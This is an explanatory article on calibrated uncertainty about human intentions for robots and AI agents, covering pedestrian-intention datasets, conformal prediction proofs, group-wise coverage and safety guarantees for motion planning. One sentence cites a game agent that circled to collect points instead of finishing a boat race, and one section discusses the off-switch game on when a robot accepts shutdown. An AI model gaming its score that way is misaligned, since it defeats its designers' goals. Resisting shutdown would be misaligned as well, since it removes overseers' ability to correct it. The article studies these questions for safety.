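# Calibrated Uncertainty About Human Intentions and Safe AI Action

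## What does it mean to be calibrated about human intentions?

A machine that works among people, or on their behalf, has to estimate what they are trying to do. Its uncertainty is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its estimates match how often those estimates are correct. For example, about 80% of the estimates it rates 80% likely should be correct. The subject overlaps with robotics, statistics and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Applications include cars that predict what pedestrians will do, household robots, and software agents that carry out instructions.

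In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren, Dixit and colleagues put a real robot at a kitchen counter with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl. A person tells it to "place the bowl in the microwave" without saying which one, and the wrong choice could wreck the microwave or start a fire. *Introspective Planning* (2024) resolves the same ambiguity by reasoning that metal doesn't belong in a microwave, so the person must mean the plastic bowl. That is probably the sensible reading, but the person may have put their lunch in the metal bowl without thinking about the material, in which case it isn't what they meant.

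### What the person says, does, intends and would want

The instruction is only what the person says. Their actions, such as which bowl they filled or which one they used yesterday, are also evidence of what they intend. Their intention is what they are trying to bring about, presumably a warm lunch, and nobody observes it directly. Someone who did intend to use the metal bowl would want something else once reminded that metal shouldn't go in a microwave.

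*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) finds problems with aligning an AI system to instructions, intentions, behaviour or informed preferences. Instructions fail when a machine follows them literally. One agent, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, circled to collect points and never finished the race. Aiming at intentions avoids this, but people sometimes form intentions from bad information or intend harm. Behaviour doesn't identify the goal behind it, because many different goals would make the same behaviour optimal, and it gives little evidence of what a person would want in an emergency they have never faced. What people would want if they were rational and informed can't be observed directly, so someone has to choose a corrective filter to apply to the preferences people actually show.

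There may be no fixed answer to what a person would want on reflection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is at best a proxy for those. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in layers and that people form them partly through interaction, including with AI systems. If there is no fixed answer, a probability has nothing to match, and calibration about what the person would want on reflection is undefined. Most technical work is less ambitious and estimates only the person's intention or next action.

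### People nearby and principals

Sometimes the machine only has to predict people who have given it no instructions, such as a pedestrian at the kerb or a co-worker reaching across a bench. It observes their position, speed, posture and perhaps gaze. If it is predicting where a person will move, the outcome is known within seconds.

We can't directly observe what a person intended, so we can't check a prediction of it the way we can check a prediction of what they did. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) distinguish the two and criticize researchers for often using "intention" and "action" prediction interchangeably. They used PIE, a set of annotated videos filmed from inside a moving car. Viewers judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and the dataset's makers averaged those votes into intention labels. By that standard, 1,285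 of 1,834 pedestrians intended to cross. In the data for predicting actions, 499 of 1,781 crossed in front of the car. Part of the gap arises because viewers judged whether pedestrians wanted to cross the street at all, not necessarily in front of that car. Still, using crossing as the label for intending to cross would mislabel many pedestrians. For *PSI* (2021), another traffic dataset, 9 to 24 annotators per video estimated the pedestrian's intention frame by frame. A predictor calibrated against labels like these is calibrated to onlookers' judgments, which is useful but isn't the same as being calibrated to what the pedestrian intended.

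The bowl scene belongs to the other setting, where the machine acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. It observes the principal's words, the surroundings and perhaps earlier requests. Ren and colleagues describe each case as an environment, an instruction and a goal that the instruction only partly reveals. They envisage getting the true answers by asking end users to state their intentions while the robot gathers its calibration data. For their experiments they labelled the data themselves, which took about an hour and a half for 400 single-step examples.

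A principal can say what they intend, but a pedestrian can't, at least not in time. The accuracy of the principal's answer depends on their honesty and attention, and the answer records only the intention they express. If a principal asks for the metal bowl and means it, the metal bowl counts as the correct answer.

A machine can often choose the right action without knowing exactly what a person intends. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) gives the example of a robot that sorts objects into bins by a rule the person has in mind, which might be "vegetables", "produce", "toys" or "orange things". These four possible intentions lead to only three actions, because vegetables and produce go into the same bin, so the robot doesn't need to determine which of those two rules the person means.

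### Accuracy, calibration and coverage

Even a perfectly observed action is an awkward standard for judging a prediction. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* that human behaviour "offers no resolvable target". What someone did is one draw from the things they might plausibly have done, so a single case cannot show that a 70% prediction was wrong. Only frequencies over many cases can, and there are several to choose from.

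Accuracy is the share of cases in which the predictor's best guess is right. For calibration, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give the standard definition, which goes back to work on rain forecasts. Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let $f(X)$ be the probability the predictor states after seeing the evidence $X$. The predictor is perfectly calibrated if

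$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=a]=a$$

for every value $a$ that it ever states. In words, among all the cases where it says 70%, the event happens in 70%. Coverage applies to a predictor that returns a set $S(X)$ of outcomes it has not ruled out. The set has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ if

$$P(Y \in S(X)) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user will tolerate.

Suppose 100 people ask a robot to fetch "the bowl". Seventy want the plastic one and thirty want the metal one. The designers want the robot's sets of candidate bowls to include the right one 95% of the time.

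| Predictor | Best guess right | Stated confidence | Set returned | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "plastic" | 70% | 70% | plastic only | 70% |
| Reads the person well, overstates its confidence | 90% | 99% | best guess only | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 95% | both bowls | 100% |

The predictor that always answers "plastic" is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about any individual. Gupta and colleagues point out that a predictor can always pass the calibration test by stating the base rate every time. The predictor that reads people well is the most accurate of the three, but it errs ten times as often as its stated confidence implies, and its prediction sets miss the coverage target. The coin-flipper's sets exceed the target because they never rule anything out.

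Even the best possible predictor may need large sets. If two outcomes are equally likely whatever the evidence, sets with 90% coverage must contain both in at least 80% of cases, however much data the designers collect.

Real systems come apart in the same ways. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, trained a predictor for a device that assists people with tremor or ataxia. From two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data it had to name which of 21 actions, such as pouring or cutting, a person in a kitchen was about to begin. It was right 40% of the time. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was also about 0.40. For a consistently overconfident model, that means a stated confidence near 80%. Remapping the confidence values on held-out data cut the error to 0.04 and left accuracy at 40%. The kitchen users had become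 no more predictable. (The paper uses "coverage" for the share of cases in which the device acts, which is a different quantity from coverage as defined above.)

A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Schwager and colleagues had small open language models predict whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given their earlier reactions. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one (54% against 49%) but had a higher calibration error (0.20 against 0.165). A baseline that only counted each reader's past likes beat both models on both measures. Training the larger model on the task raised its accuracy to 76% and lowered its calibration error to 0.006.

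Those were small models, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models' confidence also exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard tasks, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Modelling the person

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language models. *CoCoNav* (2026) lists the usual tools: confidence regions, Gaussian models of the prediction error, and chance constraints, which require a plan to keep the probability of a collision below some limit. All of them need a probability model, often a model of the person.

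Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, started from a model common in cognitive science, the noisily rational human. A person in position $x$ is more likely to take an action $u$ the better it serves their goal:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ describes the goal, such as where the person is walking, and $Q$ measures how well an action serves it. The coefficient $\beta$ traditionally measures rationality. At $\beta=0$ the person acts at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always take the best action. Fisac and colleagues reinterpreted $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model. Someone who walks in an odd direction is more likely to have a reason the model leaves out than to be irrational.

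The robot holds a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them by Bayes' rule after every observed step:

$$b^{t+1}(\beta)\propto P(u^t\mid x^t;\beta,\theta)\,b^t(\beta).$$

In a toy case, $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 10, and the person chooses between two steps whose $Q$ scores differ by 1. If they take the better step, the probability of the high-confidence value, $\beta=10$, rises from 50% to about 66%. If they take the worse one, it falls below 0.01%. Confidence therefore falls much faster than it rises. When it falls, the predictions spread out in all directions, so the robot keeps its distance. The full system also lets old observations fade, so that confidence can recover.

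To test this, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying around them. In one set-up, the walkers had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot's model did not include. The robot that updated $\beta$ almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the robots with $\beta$ fixed high or low, which came closer to the person. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well.

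That is an improvement, but the planner's 1% limit on the chance of collision applies to the chance the model predicts. Lowering $\beta$ can flatten a prediction but cannot shift it towards a destination missing from the model. The update also responds only after the person has taken a surprising step. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), which builds on the same idea, has designers choose the low-confidence value according to how much spread they want to guard against, so even the cautious fallback depends on their judgement. The 2018 planner also assumes that the person does not react to the robot, and it approximates the risk of a whole path by the risk at its worst moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on constant replanning to compensate. They also say that any theoretical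 guarantee inherits the limits of its model.

This makes distribution-free methods appealing, since their guarantees hold whatever probability distribution produced the data. The main one is conformal prediction, which uses a predictor's past errors to decide how large its prediction sets must be. Ren and colleagues stress that its coverage holds regardless of how accurate the predictor is. A bad predictor produces larger sets, but those sets don't omit the correct answer more often.

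Coverage is easier to guarantee than calibrated probabilities. Gupta and colleagues proved that common ways of rescaling a model's probabilities, including the temperature scaling often used on modern neural networks, cannot give a distribution-free guarantee of calibration, although methods that sort predictions into a limited number of bins can. Informative prediction sets with guaranteed coverage are available for any predictor. These guarantees still assume that the examples used for calibration and the new case come from the same source.

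### The claim that safety needs calibration

Many researchers who work on these methods believe that they bear on safety, and the belief comes in two strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that a machine acts more safely with calibrated uncertainty about people's intentions than the same machine without it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a system that signals doubt all the time is not very useful, and that signalling doubt is pointless if the system gives no signal when it is about to fail. Gaus and colleagues calculate that if a device acts only at confidence 0.90 or above, and its confidence in that range is off by at most 0.04, then at least 86% of its interventions match what the user was about to do.

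The strong form of the claim is that no machine can act safely among people, or for them, without calibrated uncertainty about what they intend. The closest formal result is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), where a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it. Suppose the plan is worth +1 or −1 to the person, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to +1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, while waiting for someone who stops exactly the bad plans is worth 0.6. A robot that is certain of +1 gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if the person sometimes stops a good plan by mistake.

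Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that for a robot to want to keep its off switch, "it needs to be uncertain" about the utility at stake. They also model human mistakes with a noisily rational person, but their $\beta$ scale is reversed, with 0 meaning perfect rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

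Both results concern uncertainty of any kind and one particular safety property. In the strong form, the uncertainty has to be calibrated, and safety has to include cases such as spilled coffee, pedestrians and metal bowls. A single machine that acts safely without calibrated estimates of what people intend would refute the strong form but not the weak form.

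## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage?

Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. Most applications use split conformal prediction, a simpler version from 2002. Designers train the predictor on one part of their data and use the rest, the calibration data, to measure how wrong the predictor tends to be.

### The procedure and the proof

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, give the procedure in essentially these steps:

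1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is larger the worse the outcome $y$ fits what the predictor expected from the evidence $x$.
2. Compute the score $S_i=s(X_i,Y_i)$ of each of the $n$ calibration examples, whose outcomes are known.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at rank $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
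4. For a new case with evidence $X_{n+1}$, return every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold: $C(X_{n+1})=\{y : s(X_{n+1},y)\le \hat q\}$.

Suppose a robotics team has 19 recordings of people crossing a room and tolerates misses in 10% of cases. The score is the distance between a person's predicted and actual positions after one second. The rank is $20\times 0.9=18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 distances. If that distance is 0.6 metres, the prediction set for the next person is a disc of radius 0.6 metres around their predicted position.

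Suppose the next person has already crossed the room, so the team can compute their score too and now has 20 scores. If no two scores are equal and the 20 people were equally likely to come in any order, the new score has a 1/20 probability of being in each position from smallest to largest. The disc misses the person only if their score is above the 18th smallest of the other 19, which puts it 19th or 20th overall. That happens with probability 2/20, so coverage is exactly 90%.

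The same count for any $n$ and $\alpha$ (as long as $k\le n$ and there are no ties) gives

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}\;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 19 examples, the upper bound is 95%, but coverage is exactly 90% because the rank needed no rounding. With 20 examples, the rank is 19 and coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. The lower bound holds even when scores are tied, but the upper bound is guaranteed only without ties, which can push coverage higher.

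The rule uses $n+1$ because the new case is ranked along with the $n$ recorded ones. With ten recordings, the rule picks the largest of the ten distances, which covers the next person 10/11 of the time, about 91%. The distance that covers nine of the ten recordings would cover the next person only 9/11 of the time, about 82%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the $n+1$ cases would not change their joint probability. This is true of independent draws from one population. The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the new score is equally likely to land in any position. Because the proof uses nothing else about the people or the predictor, a bad predictor gets the same coverage as a good one.

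The guarantee fails if the team calibrates on the data it trained on. The predictor has already fitted those examples, so their scores are too small and the new score tends to rank near the top. The guarantee also fails, for a similar reason, if the team compares two predictors on the calibration data and keeps the more accurate one. People who differ from those in the recordings are a harder problem. Statisticians can correct for some of these differences, for example by weighting the calibration examples, but the corrections need further information or assumptions.

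Any score gives coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice because it determines how large the sets are. If the score were a random number, then with 19 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.1$, each possible outcome's score would have a 90% chance of falling below the threshold. A robot with five options would keep 4.5 of them on average, so its sets would be useless despite having 90% coverage.

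### When the target is a list of intentions

The outcome $y$ can be a position or a label from a list. In the kitchen experiments by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes four possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each. The score of a calibration example is 1 minus the confidence in the correct option. In the scene with the two bowls, the model gave 0.44 to microwaving the plastic bowl and 0.41 to microwaving the metal one. The other two options, which involved the recycling and landfill bins, got 0.08 and 0.03. Calibration had set the score threshold at 0.79, so every option with a confidence of at least 0.21 stayed in the set. The set therefore included both bowl options, and the robot asked which bowl the person meant.

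Calibration only requires the confidence values to be computed the same way for the old cases and the new one, so the 0.44 doesn't have to mean that the person wants the plastic bowl 44% of the time.

Ren and colleagues also add a fifth option to every list, "an option not listed here". Without this option, no threshold could put the right answer into the set when all four proposals missed what the person wanted. The fifth option is the right answer in those cases, so the guarantee covers them too.

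### When the target is a path

A robot that moves among people usually needs to know where they will be over the next several steps. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) scores each future step by the distance between the predicted and true positions. The threshold for each step is then the radius of a disc around the predicted position, and the discs for all $T$ steps form a tube around the predicted path.

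The robot needs the person to stay inside the tube at every step. Discs with 95% coverage at each of 20 steps do not guarantee 95% coverage for the whole tube. If misses at different steps were independent, the person would stay inside all 20 discs only 36% of the time.

Lindemann and colleagues solve this by splitting the error rate equally over the steps. Each step gets $\alpha/T$, which is 0.25% for $\alpha=0.05$ and $T=20$. The union bound (Boole's inequality) states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of leaving the tube at one or more steps is at most $20\times 0.25\%=5\%$. The method needs at least $T/\alpha-1=399$ calibration paths. With fewer, the rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha/T)\rceil$ exceeds $n$ and the discs are infinitely large.

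The alternative is to give each path a single score, its largest error at any step:

$$S_i=\max_{1\le\tau\le T}\big\|Y^{(i)}_\tau-\hat Y^{(i)}_\tau\big\|.$$

A person stays inside the tube exactly when the largest prediction error along their path is below the threshold, so the ordinary procedure applies with the full 5% error allowance and needs only $1/\alpha-1=19$ paths.

| With α = 0.05 and T = 20 | Error split over the steps | Worst-step score |
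|---|---|---|
| Miss rate allowed | 0.25% at each step | 5% for the whole path |
| Fewest calibration paths for a finite tube | 399 | 19 |
| Threshold with 399 paths | largest of the 399 errors at each step | 380th smallest of the 399 worst errors |
| Radius of the tube | different at each step | the same at every step |

With 399 paths, a single strange recording can set the radius of a disc if the team splits the error. The team can disregard the 19 strangest paths if it uses the worst-step score instead.

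The more misses cluster, the more conservative the splitting is. If misses were independent, the true chance of leaving the tube would be 4.9%, so the bound would be nearly exact. But misses tend to cluster, because someone who turns left when the predictor expected them to go straight is also in the wrong place at every later step. In the extreme case where the same few people miss every disc, the tube fails 0.25% of the time, a twentieth of the rate the designers allowed.

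The worst-step score tends to make the tube too wide at the start. Predictions usually get worse further into the future, so the last step tends to set the radius for every step. Scaling each step's error separately before taking the maximum reduces the excess width.

For tasks with several instructions or actions, Ren and colleagues score the whole task by the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. This lowest confidence is above the cut-off exactly when the confidence at every step is, so the robot can build its prediction sets one step at a time without seeing the later steps. They need to treat each task as a single example because exchangeability is plausible between tasks but not between the steps of one task, which depend on one another and on the robot's earlier actions. A team that records 400 tasks of 20 steps each therefore has 400 calibration examples, not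 8,000.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) adapts the worst-step score to robots that make new predictions at every moment. For each look-ahead (one step, two steps and so on), the score is the largest error at any time during an encounter, over all the people nearby. This gives each look-ahead its own radius, so the near discs can be smaller than the far ones. Each radius bounds the errors at its look-ahead throughout a new encounter with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee applies to each look-ahead separately, so a planner that relies on all of them at once would need to split the error probability $\alpha$ again or take another maximum over the look-aheads.

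### What the average leaves out

The guarantee is marginal: it averages over all the cases the machine might meet. Suppose 95% of a delivery robot's encounters are with adults and 5% are with children. Its regions contain the true path for 98% of the adults and 38% of the children. Overall coverage is

$$0.95\times 0.98+0.05\times 0.38=0.95.$$

The coverage guarantee holds even though the robot is wrong about most of the children it meets. Children make up 5% of its encounters but account for 62% of its misses.

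Coverage can easily be too low for children even when the procedure is followed correctly and average coverage is on target. All the cases share one threshold, and most of the scores that determine it come from adults. If children move less predictably, many of the prediction errors for children will exceed a threshold that suits adults. A better predictor might help, but designers can't tell from the average coverage that they need one.

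*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect from a drug. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients even if they are wrong for every patient under 25. Barber and colleagues observe that a highly precise prediction for someone else does not comfort a patient who gets inaccurate information.

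### What one calibration set guarantees

The guarantee also averages over calibration sets. In the example with 19 recordings, the 90% is an average over many imaginary teams, each of which records 19 people and then meets one new person. A real team records 19 people once and uses the same threshold for years. Ren and colleagues, as well as Binny and Dixit, point out that the marginal guarantee, read strictly, would require fresh calibration data for every new case.

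Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out what a single calibration set guarantees. ("Inductive" is an older name for "split".) The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores. When there are no ties, the share of the population that falls below it behaves like the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. If $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, the coverage that a particular set $D_n$ delivers therefore follows a Beta distribution:

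$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid D_n\big)\sim \mathrm{Beta}\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\ \alpha(n+1)\big).$$

The distribution of coverage has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. Statisticians had known this distribution since the 1940s from a related method, tolerance regions, and Vovk showed how it carries over to conformal prediction.

With 19 recordings and a 90% target, the standard deviation of true coverage is 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of teams would have true coverage below 90%, and about 8% would have coverage below 80%, without knowing it. With 999 recordings, the standard deviation falls to just under one point. Small calibration sets therefore give valid coverage on average, but a designer who has only one set has good reason to want a large one.

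Designers can also protect against an unlucky draw of calibration examples by calibrating to a higher coverage level. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and choose the level so that, with 99% probability over the draw of those examples, coverage reaches the user's target. For a 90% target, this means calibrating at a little over 93%. Vovk gives a simpler but cruder rule, which lowers the target error rate by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that coverage falls short. In this case, it would require calibrating at 97.6%.

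These results require independent draws from one population, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. They are also specific to the split method. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration, but it must retrain the predictor for every candidate outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, with some contrived scores, the full method would miss essentially every future case for a share of calibration sets close to $\alpha$.

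Measuring coverage in a trial adds another source of noise, because the number of test cases is limited. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, a 2026 paper on approximating engineering simulations with less computation, describes measured coverage as a binomial variable whose success rate is drawn from the Beta distribution. The binomial part becomes negligible only with about a million test cases. With 400 calibration examples and 100 test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is over three percentage points, and most of it comes from the test. A robot with a 90% target that reaches 87% in a trial of 100 tasks may therefore be working as designed.

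### Why no method covers every individual case

What people would presumably like is coverage for each individual, given everything the machine can observe about them:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for almost every } x.$$

Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for each particular $x$ under every possible distribution, and Vovk built on their argument to prove a version of the result. The theorem applies whenever the evidence is so detailed that the same $x$ never occurs twice, as with a pedestrian's exact position, speed and posture.

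Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. Take any population, any particular pedestrian $x$ and any outcome $y$, however absurd, such as a sudden sprint backwards. Now invent a second population that is identical except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, it produces exactly this pedestrian doing exactly this. In the second population, a pedestrian who looks exactly like $x$ always sprints backwards, so a method that covers every individual must include the sprint in its set for $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the method only sees $n$ examples, and the chance that any of them is the invented one is at most $n\varepsilon$. It can hardly tell the two populations apart, so it must include the sprint almost as often in the original one:

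$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha-n\varepsilon.$$

Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the set contains the sprint with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The same bound holds for every other outcome.

For a list of five options and $\alpha=0.1$, the sets must then contain at least 4.5 options on average, which is no better than scoring the options with random numbers. For a quantity that can take any value, the expected length of the interval is infinite. This is true even when the actual population is well behaved, because the guarantee must also hold for populations that are not. Designers can avoid this by assuming that similar people behave similarly. With enough data, they can get close to individual coverage, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

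Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require coverage only for every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, rather than for every individual. A crude way to meet this requirement is to run the ordinary method with an error rate of $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fell on one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most $\alpha\delta/\delta=\alpha$. To protect every subgroup of 5% or more at a 95% level, designers would need 99.75% coverage overall. That takes at least 399 examples for a finite region, and the regions are generally much wider.

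Barber and colleagues proved that any method that protects all subgroups of that size, without assumptions about the distribution, must produce sets about as large as the crude method would at its best. The sets must be this large because the guarantee has to cover even subgroups whose members have nothing in common except that the predictor fails on them.

### Calibrating group by group

Designers can manage this problem by naming the groups in advance and computing a separate threshold for each from its own calibration examples. The rank argument then applies within each group. The delivery robot would get one radius for adults and a larger one for children, with 95% coverage for both. The adults' regions would shrink because their coverage would drop from 98% to 95%.

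A separate coverage guarantee for children requires more data. A finite prediction region at the 95% level needs at least 19 children in the calibration data, and if children are 5% of encounters, the team has to record about 380 encounters. With only 19 children, there is still a 13.5% chance that true coverage among children is below 90%. Vovk suggests having at least about 100 examples in each group, which here means recording about 2,000 encounters.

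Groups can also be defined by the outcome, such as the person's true intention. If only 4% of people want the metal bowl, sets with 95% marginal coverage could leave it out every time. To prevent this, designers compare each candidate intention only with calibration examples in which that was the true intention. Vovk tested this label-wise calibration on 4,601 messages, each either legitimate email or spam, with 999 used for calibration and a target error rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits, the ordinary method missed the right label for 3.6% of legitimate email and 9.1% of spam. With label-wise calibration, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%. Undecided answers, with both labels in the set, rose only slightly in this case, from 0.4% to 1.2% of messages.

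Using a separate threshold for each intention works less well when many intentions are rare because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, a label with fewer than about $1/\alpha$ calibration examples is always in the set. A household robot with dozens of rarely requested tasks on its list could never rule them out. The method also doesn't fit lists that a language model writes anew for each scene. Option B is a different action in every kitchen, so a threshold for "B" doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular intention. Designers would first have to sort the options into lasting categories.

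People also belong to several groups at once, such as children and pedestrians at night. Barber and colleagues handle overlaps by giving each case the largest threshold of any group it belongs to, after a small correction. This protects every group in the family that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Whether the regions stay reasonably small depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups of the form "everyone similar to this person", where $d$ numbers describe a person, the VC dimension is $d+1$. Their result for small regions requires the VC dimension to be well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, which is about 38 for $n = 100{,}000$ recorded encounters and $\delta = 5\%$. Four features, such as position and velocity, give a VC dimension of 5, which looks feasible, but a raw camera image with thousands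 of pixels gives a VC dimension in the thousands, which is far too high.

Other researchers have looked for coverage targets between the average and the individual that don't require a list of groups. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) uses an $L^k$ norm, a kind of average that gives more weight to large values when $k$ is above 1. This can penalize a method for concentrating its misses on a few kinds of cases, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for any one person.

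Group-wise calibration still averages within each group. A radius that covers 95% of children may cover nearly all teenagers and few toddlers. The machine also has to recognise which group a person belongs to. If it takes a tall twelve-year-old for an adult, it uses the adult radius, so the guarantee for children applies to people the machine classifies as children. The designers have to think of each group before they look at the calibration data, and find enough of its members to record. If only three wheelchair users appear in the recordings, the team can give them an infinite region or pool them with everyone else, and neither is much use to a robot that has to get past them.

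## When does coverage of human movement make a plan safe?

A region that contains a person 95% of the time improves safety only if a planner uses it. Lindemann and colleagues showed how a planner can use the tubes described above to provide a guarantee about the robot's own path.

### From a radius to a distance

Designers can write the safety requirement as a function $c(x,y)$ of the robot's position $x$ and the person's position $y$, which must never be negative. For a robot that has to stay half a metre away, $c(x,y)=\|x-y\|-0.5$. At a future step $\tau$, the planner doesn't know the person's true position $Y_\tau$. It has a prediction $\hat Y_\tau$ and a calibrated radius $r_\tau$, so it demands a margin:

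$$c(x_\tau,\hat Y_\tau)\ \ge\ L\,r_\tau.$$

Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $c$, the most that $c$ can change when the person moves by one metre. When $c$ is a distance, $L=1$, because someone who moves one metre gets at most one metre closer to the robot.

The proof of safety takes two lines. At any step where the person is inside their disc,

$$c(x_\tau,Y_\tau)\ \ge\ c(x_\tau,\hat Y_\tau)-L\,\|Y_\tau-\hat Y_\tau\|$$
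$$\ge\ L\,r_\tau-L\,r_\tau\ =\ 0.$$

The first line follows from Lipschitz continuity. The second follows from the planner's constraint and a prediction error of at most $r_\tau$. The person is inside all the discs with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the robot keeps the required distance from the person at every step with at least that probability.

Suppose a robot has to stay at least 0.5 metres from a person walking down a corridor. The predictor puts the person at the 4-metre mark one second from now, and the calibrated disc around that point has a radius of 0.6 metres. The planner must therefore keep the robot at least 1.1 metres from the 4-metre mark at that moment, so it rejects a plan that crosses the corridor at 5 metres and accepts one that crosses at 5.2. Under the accepted plan, if the person walks 0.6 metres further than predicted, the gap is 0.6 metres, which is enough.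 An error of 0.9 metres in either direction puts the person outside the disc, but the gap is 0.3 metres if they walked further than predicted and 2.1 metres if they stopped short.

A violation therefore requires a miss, but not every miss causes one, so the true violation rate can be well below $\alpha$. However, the guarantee applies only at the moments the planner checks. One of Lindemann and colleagues' planners works in half-second steps, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres between checks.

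### Why the guarantee survives optimisation

A planner searches through many paths and picks the best one that meets its constraints. The proof holds however the planner chooses, because every plan that keeps its distance from the tube is safe when the tube contains the person's real path. With $\alpha=0.05$, the tube misses that path in at most 5% of encounters, and only then might some of those plans be unsafe. Even a planner that searched for the most dangerous plan allowed would therefore violate the distance in at most 5% of encounters.

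Optimisation uses up the margin because the shortest permitted path often runs along the edge of the tube. A path there turns more of the misses into violations, but optimisation can't increase the number of misses.

The alternative is to estimate a separate collision risk for each plan and accept any plan whose estimate is low enough. This has the advantage of counting only the movements that would bring the person into the robot's way, but an optimiser that searches over the estimates tends to select plans whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the planner tests 1,000 candidate plans, running a separate set of 100 simulated futures for each. If every plan's true risk is 5%, on average 37 will show at most one collision and pass, including about six that show none. The planner then picks one of these plans, having badly underestimated its risk. More simulations shrink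 the error, but selection always biases the estimate downward. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023) lists "the bias in the trajectory selection" among the drawbacks of planners that generate many trajectories and estimate the risk of each.

*Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (Dawson, Jasour and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches on simulated robots moving around obstacles whose positions were uncertain. One planner optimised against sampled estimates of the risk. The other used "shadows", sets that contain the whole obstacle with a known probability. With a risk limit of 1%, the sampling planner's paths had a true collision risk of 20.85% and the shadow planner's had 0.48%. In a different scene with a 10% limit, the figures were 9.22% and 1.65%. The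 shadow planner's paths were 72% longer in the first scene and 7% longer in the second.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Dawson and colleagues blame a sampling method that can't measure low probabilities accurately, although an optimiser will presumably make this worse by finding the places where the estimates are too low. Their sets also differ from conformal ones. They assume Gaussian errors with a known spread, and for each plan they grow a new shadow around the obstacle until the shadow touches the robot. Under that assumption, the resulting bound is correct for every plan. Designers can build a conformal tube without knowing the distribution, but they lose the guarantee if they adjust the tube's size to suit the plan.

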